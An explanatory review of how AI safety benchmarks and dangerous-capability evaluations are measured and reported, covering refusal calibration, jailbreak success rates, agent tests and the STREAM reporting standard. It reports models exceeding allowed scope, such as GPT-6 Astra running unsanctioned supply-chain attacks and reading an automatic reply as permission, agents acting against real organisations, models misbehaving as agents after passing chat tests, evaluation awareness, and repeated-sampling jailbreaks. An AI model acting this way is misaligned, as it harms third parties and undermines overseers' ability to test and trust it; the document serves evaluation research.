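One recommendation is for benchmark makers to map what their tests leave out, sorting risks by whether testers are aware of them and whether anyone understands them. Testers know about toxic language and understand it, so a fixed test works. They also know that new jailbreaks will appear, but not what these will look like, so they have to work from scenarios. Other risks are well understood in a neighbouring field but missing from AI tests, and testers have to find those by reading that field's research. Risks that nobody has thought of can be found only through open-ended exploration.

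Some of the paper's examples fit the map awkwardly. The paper lists harmful behaviour among many interacting agents under unforeseen risks, although the example comes from an existing benchmark. The map is still useful, because a developer who fills it in has to admit where the testing stopped.

### From refusal rates to frequencies

Yu and colleagues also want benchmark makers to express risk as likelihood times severity, as engineers do. They begin with likelihood, using a simple formula:

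calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Here, prevalence is the share of real user queries that fall into a category. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges between users and chatbots. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results matter only as an illustration. These are the figures for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, with the last two columns recalculated from the first two:

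| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | About one query in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 14,600 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 87 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 830 |

The model refuses sexual and violent requests at about the same rate, but users ask for sexual content far more often, so they would get unwanted sexual answers nearly ten times as often as unwanted violent ones.

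An earlier version of the paper gave 1.15 × 10⁻² for violence and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. Recalculating from its inputs gave different values, about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and 9.0 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. The current version has the same two results under the opposite labels, and its figures for both categories follow from the inputs for all 20 models, so the earlier version probably had two column headings swapped. If so, the recalculated values were also wrong, because they paired each refusal rate with the other category's prevalence.

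The general argument still holds after the correction, because similar refusal rates still go with a tenfold difference in exposure. But the correction reverses the practical advice. A developer relying on the earlier figures would have improved the violence filter first.

The adjustment that Yu and colleagues say preserves the ranking of models does so within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but not always when the categories are added up. Across all the benchmark's prompts, including some in categories outside the four that were calibrated, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% and Llama 3 8B refused 70.9%. Yet the four calibrated failure frequencies sum to about 2.0% of queries for Opus and 1.4% for Llama, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common. Which model looks safer can therefore depend on whether one counts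 failures on test prompts or estimates how often users are likely to encounter them.

The formula has no term for severity, so it counts one explicit story the same as one set of instructions for an attack. It also assumes that the people asking are ordinary users, whereas determined attackers are rare and try many times. The prevalence of requests about something like biological weapons in everyday chat is close to zero, so the calibrated frequency would be close to zero even for a model that refused nothing. A developer could not use that frequency to support a claim like Anthropic's about its biological safeguards.

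Yu and colleagues accept that collections of usage data like WildChat are not representative, and claim only that even rough prevalence estimates can change how one reads a benchmark. The benchmark and the usage data may also cover different requests within the same category. A benchmark maker picks sexual requests that a model ought to refuse, while real users' sexual requests may include many that a company's rules allow. If so, multiplying the benchmark's failure rate by the category's prevalence overstates the problem.

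### Adding severity

To bring in severity, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a company that runs a chatbot. They multiply five rough figures:

- The model fails on 0.6% of copyright requests that use a jailbreak.
- About 1% of queries are of this kind. This is really the share of all jailbreak attempts, since nobody has a reliable figure for the copyright ones.
- About 0.2% of violations lead to a lawsuit or payment, judging by the ratio of American copyright cases to takedown notices.
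- A platform with a thousand daily users gets about 3.65 million queries a year.
- A typical damages award is about $31,600.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000. The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, meant to show that a failure rate well below 1% can still cost money.

One of the inputs, the $31,600 award, is probably too low. The formula needs the ordinary average, but $31,600 is the average on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to the typical award. A few huge awards pull the ordinary average up. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that the paper reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the yearly cost comes to roughly $180,000. An estimate like this can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but readers can see each assumption and correct it.

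The team then built its own small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. It took its severity levels from a clinical assessment tool and asked experts to turn them into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Most of the 36 benchmarks with severity levels lack this kind of justification. A language model graded the answers and matched expert judgement exactly on 77% of a sample of 30.

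For conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, the estimated potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave below-standard answers 12.5% of the time, and the difference comes from the estimate that about 20 times as many of these conversations take place with OpenAI's model. Per conversation, the weighted shortfall was larger for Claude. A public-health official would want the total, because it indicates where an improvement would help the most people, but a school choosing between the models should use the result per conversation instead. Both could fairly call their number "risk", so a safety claim based on either has to specify which it is.

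### What a score stands for

The third remedy comes from measurement theory, the study of when numbers represent real quantities. A temperature has a fixed meaning because the scale is anchored to physical events such as water freezing. Safety scores mostly lack such anchors. If a model's toxicity score falls by half, the harm to users may not fall by half, because nobody has checked how the two are related. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly tie their definitions or stand-in measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard. They recommend that benchmark makers define each harm separately, say whose values decide what counts as harmful, and record the exact versions of the model, the prompts and the grader.

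These problems aren't confined to safety. In *Measuring what Matters*, an Oxford-led project, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model then cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 by hand and coded them.

Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offer any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to. Most define what they measure, but in 47.8% of those cases the definition is contested or unsettled. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Only 16.0% use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead would hold with different questions.

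Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore less precise than their decimals suggest, but the errors would have to run very heavily in one direction for the true figure to be a majority rather than 16%. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concern alignment, so the figures mainly describe tests of ability.

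One of the review's examples shows how a good test can support a bad inference. AIME is an American maths competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with. Safety tests can have the same problem. If the harmful requests in a test are kept short and clear to make grading easy, the results are weak evidence of how the model responds to long, ambiguous ones.

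The way a test is scored is another hidden influence on how it ranks models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the study of 56 benchmarks discussed earlier, compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. It found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For instance, one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests with free answers.

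Refusal may have several parts that vary independently, in which case two good safety tests can disagree. The study doesn't conclude that the tests are badly made, but a reader still needs to know which part the developer tested.

### Comparing attack success rates

Testers who try to make a model misbehave, a practice called red teaming, often report an attack success rate. People use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many such comparisons mean very little.

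Before comparing two attack success rates, evaluators need to check that both estimate the same kind of quantity, and then that each measures it properly. In medicine, for example, it would be wrong to call a new drug better because more patients were alive two years after taking it than three years after taking the old one. Both survival rates may be accurate, but they cover different lengths of time.

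A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on one model reported success rates of 89% for the researchers' own method and 31% for an older one. For the older method, the researchers generated one answer to each harmful request. For their own, they generated 392 answers, let a scoring program pick the most promising, and counted a success if that one was harmful. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The gap in success rates may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the method.

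Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by rerunning part of the study with 49 answers per request under each setting. Nearly all the settings had about the same success rate on single answers, around 20%. The large gains appeared when they counted the best of many answers. They also sent unmodified harmful requests 50 times each to a model that a large comparison had ranked among the safest. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests, while the best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that comparison had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who advertises a new attack should probably first show that it works better than repeating the original request.

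The requests in a benchmark may be a poor sample of harmful requests. The same large comparison included prompts about how adult website subscriptions work, which no company's rules seem to forbid a model from explaining. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of its ten prompts on political activity clearly violated OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the other nine may simply be useful.

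Even with identical prompts and attempts, the judge can create a difference between models. The judge is usually another language model that decides whether each attack worked. If α is the true success rate, the rate one should expect to see is

reported rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Suppose two models are equally safe, and attacks truly succeed against each 50% of the time. Against model A, the judge catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures. Against model B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the reported success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. (The paper gives the rates and the accuracy, and the other figures follow from them.) In practice, the inventors of one attack noticed that their judges often mistook a harmless type of answer from Claude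 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

### Answers and actions

Some safety tests use questions rather than attacks. The tester describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, or which action is right. One item in a well-known benchmark casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that answers like these are not good evidence of how a model will act as an agent.

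An agent works through a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information, keeps notes for it and turns its output into actions. Anyone who infers an agent's conduct from a questionnaire must assume that the model's answers indicate how it will behave in its scaffold, and that its behaviour in a few situations indicates how it will behave in the many it will meet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the scaffold.

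They compare how a questionnaire and a real deployment would present the same situation. In the questionnaire, the model reads in a short text that it will soon be replaced and could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. A working agent would get a stream of office chat about lunch, a fire-safety document, a cheerful email about a model upgrade and a folder of deployment instructions. Nobody would ask it the question or point out that a moral choice was coming. It would also have far more options than yes and no, could reach a harmful result through steps that each looked innocent, and might have a memory and a plan that influenced what it did next.

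The evidence is uneven. Some of it shows only that tools make models more capable. For example, one model with access to tools scored 27.3% on a set of questions about dates, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. That has little to do with whether a model's stated intentions are reliable. The better evidence comes from studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat and then carried out the same requests as agents. In another experiment, after researchers gave a misaligned model standard safety training, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks.

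In pressure tests by Sehwag and colleagues, models often broke a rule they could identify. This supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly, because knowing a rule isn't quite the same as predicting one's own conduct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the matter still an open empirical question, which is much more cautious than their title.

They would keep questionnaires for narrow risks in products that only chat. For agents, they want tests in realistic settings with real opportunities to misbehave. To check whether such a test works, they suggest that researchers deliberately train a model to have a known bad tendency, then see whether the test detects it in several scaffolds and situations. A test that misses the tendency is useless for detecting it. Passing this check is only a minimum standard, because a model that recognises when it is being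 tested could still go undetected.

### What imperfect benchmarks are still good for

People who build benchmarks know about most of these limitations. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an early version of a shared industry test, acknowledges that benchmarks can mislead and encourage narrow research goals, but defends them as a way to identify problems and measure and track improvements.

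A safety test gives strong evidence when it finds a problem. If a model gives dangerous instructions in a test, then it can give dangerous instructions, however odd the prompt or badly chosen the sample. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism, since showing that a failure is possible doesn't require measuring how often attacks succeed. A developer can act on a single bad answer the same day. Passing a test is much weaker evidence of safety, because the result covers only the prompts that testers thought of and the number of times they tried them.

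Tracking improvements is harder, but it doesn't require a perfect test. If a company runs the same prompts on its old and new models, with the same number of attempts and a judge whose errors it has checked on both, a drop in failures is evidence of improvement, even if nobody can convert it into injuries avoided. The comparison can mislead if the prompts have leaked into the training data, and it stops being informative once every model does well. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks already separated the top models poorly. They conclude that scores remain useful evidence if readers also know about these weaknesses and how the developer ran the test. They advise against a single safety score, and report a model's capability, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness separately.

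Yu and colleagues also want to keep benchmarks. They suggest treating a failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a structure to hold more than its expected load. This works only for requests like the ones in the test. As a measure of risk across all queries, the raw failure rate can be far too high. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19% of AIR's sexual prompts, but by the paper's own formula that leads to an unwanted answer in only about 1% of all queries. The margin would have to rest partly on expert judgement about how much worse failures could get after release. It would still be a guess, but other people could dispute it if the developer published it next to the score.

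## Reporting dangerous-capability tests so that readers can check the conclusion

Developers conclude from most dangerous-capability evaluations that a model can't do something, or can't do it well enough to matter. To check that conclusion, a reader needs both the model's score and the score that would have worried the developer. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually publish scores without explaining why those scores indicate safety.

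### From score to conclusion

One of his examples is OpenAI's biology testing of o3, a model from April 2025. OpenAI published results for four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be informative. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but not yet able to. The conclusion may have been right, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. But OpenAI didn't explain how it converted test scores into an estimate of how much help a novice would get, or what result would have changed its mind.

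Another example is Anthropic's cyber testing of Claude Opus 4. On one set of four hacking exercises, the model solved the easy one and one of the three medium ones. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had solved none. On three larger simulated networks, Anthropic gave no scores and wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities. A reader couldn't tell how many of the networks Opus 4 had passed, or how many it would have had to pass for Anthropic to reach a different conclusion.

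A plausible conclusion can also be hard to check. Stein-Perlman accepts that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models weren't dangerous, but the company hadn't published the thresholds it compared the scores with.

Stein-Perlman also thinks the companies' scores are too low because of poor elicitation. Meta once reported a cyber score of 5% that other researchers raised to 100% with better elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of a similar test, where METR had earlier got 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's weren't directly comparable, but didn't explain why. He says these examples are cherry-picked because the companies disclose too little for a systematic study.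 They still show that elicitation can change a score by more than the difference between one model and the next.

No one replied on behalf of the companies in the comments under the post. One reader defended Anthropic's very demanding thresholds, arguing that even a high score might mean little in practice because the tests don't require a model to keep track of a long job or learn as it goes. The same reader still couldn't see why Anthropic considered Opus 4 possibly dangerous but not its sister model, Sonnet 4.

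### What STREAM requires

Stein-Perlman wants companies to publish their results, how they interpret them and what would change their minds, and thinks this should be easy. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned much the same request into a detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The eight authors include staff of METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and GovAI, a research institute for AI policy. The three lead authors each drafted a version separately, starting from an older checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti. They then combined the drafts and revised the result with comments from 23 outside experts in governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

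STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how consistently |
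| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested; which safeguards were on; prompts, tools, attempts and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test, and under what conditions; or why there is no human comparison, and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have overturned it; likely near-term improvement; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

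No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. For instance, some of the grading criteria apply only to human graders and others only to model graders.

The threat criteria require a developer to state how much a test can prove. A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a capable model would have passed, but a high score is weak evidence that the model has it. Developers should decide how they will interpret the results before they see them, and must disclose whether they did.

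The baseline criteria allow a comparison with another model if a comparison with humans isn't practical, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than one people have already accepted, while the whole series moves past the level that would once have worried them. Anthropic runs this risk when it relies on its verdict on Mythos 5.1 to judge Opus 5.5.

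For each criterion, a report gets one point, half a point or nothing. Half a point requires everything on a list of minimum details, and a full point also requires all or most of a longer list. On uncertainty, for example, a report gets half a point for giving a confidence interval and a full point if it also gives the number of runs. The scorer grades each test separately, but can apply the interpretation criteria once to the whole report. Half points are meant to reward honest but incomplete efforts. McCaslin and colleagues hold that outsiders can't properly scrutinise a report that falls short of full marks.

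STREAM deliberately covers only benchmarks, not red teaming or uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. Scorers count only what is in the model report, so a human baseline from the benchmark's original paper earns no credit unless the developer's report includes it. Most importantly, STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer can get full marks for a badly designed test or a reckless interpretation, as long as the report gives readers enough information to notice the problem.

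### One test, reported twice

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, tests its new model, Teal 2, on 150 multiple-choice questions about why virology experiments fail. In its model report, it writes that Teal 2 scored 58%, slightly more than Teal 1's 54%, and that the model therefore doesn't give meaningful help with biological weapons. Under STREAM, it would have to add details like these:

| Subject | What Larkfield adds |
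|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The concern is a small group with some training in biology that can't get its experiments to work. The questions cover this obstacle, but not acquiring materials or carrying out an attack. |
| Elicitation | The 58% is for the public version, which declined to answer 21 questions. A version without refusal training, given web search and better prompts, scored 72%. |
| Human baseline | Fourteen virologists with doctorates averaged 61%. They had eight hours and could use the internet, but not AI. |
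| Uncertainty | The 95% intervals are 50–66% for the public version, 65–79% for the version without refusal training, and 53–69% for the virologists. |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Before testing, Larkfield told a government institute that a score below 45% would rule out expert-level troubleshooting, and that one above the virologists' average would lead it to add safeguards. |

The short version no longer supports its own conclusion. Teal 2 got 87 of the 150 questions right, but it answered only 129, so its accuracy on those was 67%. Larkfield had treated refusals as a sign that the model didn't know the answer. Someone who got around the refusals would have a model that scores 72%, well above the cutoff Larkfield had committed to for ruling the ability out. The model may not be better than the virologists, since the two intervals overlap, but Larkfield's own rule now requires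 it to add safeguards or explain why it won't.

The comparison with Teal 1 also means little. The gain of four percentage points is six questions out of 150, which could easily be due to chance. Even if the gain were real, its small size would be reassuring only if someone had shown that Teal 1 was harmless.

Fuller reporting can also strengthen a developer's case. Suppose instead that the public version of Teal 2 had scored 30% and the version without refusal training had scored 34% (with an interval of about 26–42%). Larkfield could then have claimed with some confidence that Teal 2 lacked this ability, because even the top of that interval would be below the 45% it had registered in advance. The public version's score alone couldn't have supported the claim, since a low score might only reflect refusals.

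### What three real reports contained

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team chose these reports, which were all published before the standard existed, because they were among the most detailed available. Two researchers scored most of the tests independently, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then settled disagreements together and sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment. They had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of it.

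Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met by at least one test in the reports, and eight were fully met. No single test came close to meeting 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report considerably by including both.

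Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than those models but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test. This comparison doesn't prove that Gemini was dangerous, but it suggests that Google DeepMind needed to justify its conclusion that the model wasn't.

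OpenAI's virology result shows how much a test's format can matter. On questions with one correct option, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, which requires picking every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden the improvement. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer format, but not how this might affect the result. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

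Every report failed the same seven criteria. No report included a sample question, a full description of the elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't say which combination of results would have changed its overall judgement.

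Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time, and three reports from one spring can't represent the industry today. But some of the same gaps remain. *Evaluation Cards*, the large 2026 survey of published benchmark results described earlier, found that basic test settings were usually missing.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Larkfield's two scores, 58% and 72%, differ partly because the public version had refusal training. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that developers always test models and report the results both before and after adding safeguards. The first set of results indicates what an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model, and the second shows whether the safeguards work.

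If a developer reports only the results with safeguards, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects strong safeguards or a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. AgentHarm scores have the same ambiguity. A model that lacks the knowledge may also have weak safeguards, which could fail on the next model if it is more capable.

Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from its answers to the chemistry questions in WMDP, which are harmless enough that models don't refuse them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

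| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 know about the same amount, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests far more often. Three of the models refuse most such requests, but someone who stole o1 would get a more knowledgeable model than someone who stole Gemini. A table that reported only knowledge or only compliance would hide one of these differences.

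The conclusions about particular models are much weaker. The team sorted the models using cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it calls arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts as less knowledgeable, and therefore perhaps safe for wider access, only because the knowledge cut-off is 60%. At 50%, it would be in the same group as o1. A model can also comply with a request but give incorrect instructions.

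Removing a model's safeguards doesn't guarantee a higher score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version of o1 with safeguards did better than the one without. The training that makes a model stop refusing may also have made it slightly worse at the task. A developer who tests only the version without safeguards could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

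Readers can easily misread a test result if they don't know which safeguards were on. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI's models a security exercise in a simulation and looked for attacks on software outside the exercise's scope. Before testing, it switched off the cyber classifiers, filters meant to block such activity. GPT-6 Astra, then about to become OpenAI's flagship model, completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on) in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rates for the older models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were 6.3% and zero.

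Like Anthropic's agent tests of Opus 5.5, AISI's test measured a model's own tendencies without the product's full safeguards, so its 29.2% result doesn't measure the risk from the product. To estimate how often the product would complete such an attack, someone would have to run the same simulation with the classifiers on. AISI considers evaluation awareness the main limitation of the result.

The wording of the instructions also matters. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. Astra also often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took the reply as approval. People may disagree about how much of this to blame on the model, but they need to know about the automatic reply to judge.

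The number of runs also affects how confident readers can be about the size of the difference between the models. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. If that guess is right, the 95% intervals are roughly 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would still look clearly worse, but "nearly five times as often" would be a very rough estimate.

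In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. This description and AISI's finding could both be right, because OpenAI was describing tests in browsing and workplace settings, and AISI a cyber exercise without classifiers. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

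AISI published a long list of limitations with a test from December 2026 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had good defences and no deliberately planted weakness. The models' safeguards were again off, no security staff were watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was disabled because it didn't work well in the simulation.

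AISI also disclosed that a wrongly configured router had let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models had in effect begun from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over such a network once they have a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. Without the disclosure, almost any reader would have concluded that the models could do both.

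The other limitations affect the results in different directions. The absence of security staff made the test easier than a real attack, while more computing time or a human partner might have improved the models' results. AISI regards the capabilities it measured as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. Only a test with those safeguards on could support the claim about them.

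Testing without safeguards can itself be dangerous. AISI ran its December test with the internet off, but in another exercise in 2026, with seven models and 122 runs, it switched off the classifiers and left the internet on to match what a capable human attacker could do. Some of the agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, AISI had listed the systems that were out of scope but hadn't explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet. FAR.AI also wants government institutes to have access to unprotected models under strict security, and this incident shows why the security matters.

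### Advice from the government institutes

Canada's innovation department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of the guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include several governments' AI institutes. The document covers any kind of AI test by any kind of evaluator. Its advice is for evaluators to explain the purpose of the test and the use it is meant to represent, then the method, the exact system and settings, and the uncertainty and limitations. Evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest. STREAM's closest requirement to this disclosure is narrower, and applies to a developer that helped create the benchmark, which must explain its role.

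The network wants almost all results to be reported with confidence intervals. In ISED's example, a model's score of 83 correct answers out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, which is too wide to show that a model with 87 correct answers is better.

An interval doesn't correct for weak elicitation. If a model had too little time to finish, repeating the test under the same limit will give a more precise estimate of what it can do in that time, but not of what it could do with longer. AISI handled this well when it published results from an earlier simulated attack. It plotted the number of steps each model completed against the amount of text it had processed, and noted how many runs each part of the chart was based on. The models were still improving at the largest text budgets, so readers could see that the scores weren't the best the models could do.

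The network is more cautious than McCaslin and colleagues about fixed formats. It expects templates to become more common, and points to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but warns that overly rigid rules can encourage gaming or limit innovation. It also thinks the amount of disclosure should depend on a system's potential impact and risk. That seems a sensible reason to say little about a customer-service chatbot, but a weaker one for a frontier model, since developers run dangerous-capability tests because the potential harm is large.

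Some of STREAM's criteria would transfer easily to other areas. A cyber test also needs a stated threat, a description of the elicitation and a stated result that would have changed the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending the standard to cyber and to AI systems that improve themselves would be fairly straightforward. Other groups have since written guidance on related subjects. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, for instance, covers the risks from models that a company uses internally before announcing them, and offers one format for the reports required under Californian, New York and EU rules.

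### Secrecy, cost and weak tests

The most obvious objection is that detailed reports could help attackers. It may be dangerous to publish a question about how to modify a pathogen or a method that gets around a model's refusals. Published test questions can also leak into the training data of later models.

These are good reasons to withhold some details. In one of STREAM's sample texts, the developer blacks out the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps, but still shows the kind of task and how it ranks in difficulty. The institutes' network suggests describing how experts built and checked a secret dataset, perhaps with harmless made-up examples. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer show it to an independent body that publicly vouches for it.

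But many of the omissions that Reed and colleagues found had little to do with secrecy. Publishing a confidence interval, the number of questions in a test or the average score of a group of virologists would not help anyone build a weapon, and some of this information was already in the benchmarks' original papers. Deciding whether to describe elicitation is harder, because the description may have commercial value or help attackers, but it is also one of the details that readers most need.

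How much effort a report takes depends on whether the developer has already done the work it describes. McCaslin and colleagues found that they could meet many of the criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template, which could save time for teams preparing a report just before a release. Human baselines are more expensive. In an invented example in the STREAM paper, 15 experts each get up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses and recruitment. A large AI company can afford that, but a small research group may not be able to. STREAM doesn't require a human baseline, but a report without one must explain why and give some other point of comparison.

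Companies may also want to stay flexible, because they often weigh many kinds of evidence together and a rule set in advance could later look foolish. Reed and colleagues therefore ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk, which the company could revise if it explained why. This is a reasonable compromise, but a company under pressure to release a model could also revise the set for bad reasons, and outsiders would have to judge its explanation.

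The most serious objection is that a complete report can describe a weak test. Larkfield could have decided that only a score above 95% would be concerning, registered that threshold in advance with the government institute, reported everything else perfectly, and received full marks under STREAM. Stein-Perlman thinks at least two of the biology thresholds that Anthropic published for Claude 4 were absurd.

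Publishing its test results and how it interpreted them made Anthropic's safety claims easier to criticise. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had written that one of its biology benchmarks was saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous capability. For Claude 4, it reported that the models were below that benchmark's threshold, without mentioning its earlier doubts. Stein-Perlman noticed the omission because both statements were public. Under STREAM, Anthropic would have had to state for each test whether a low score was still strong evidence of safety, and readers could have compared its answers across models.

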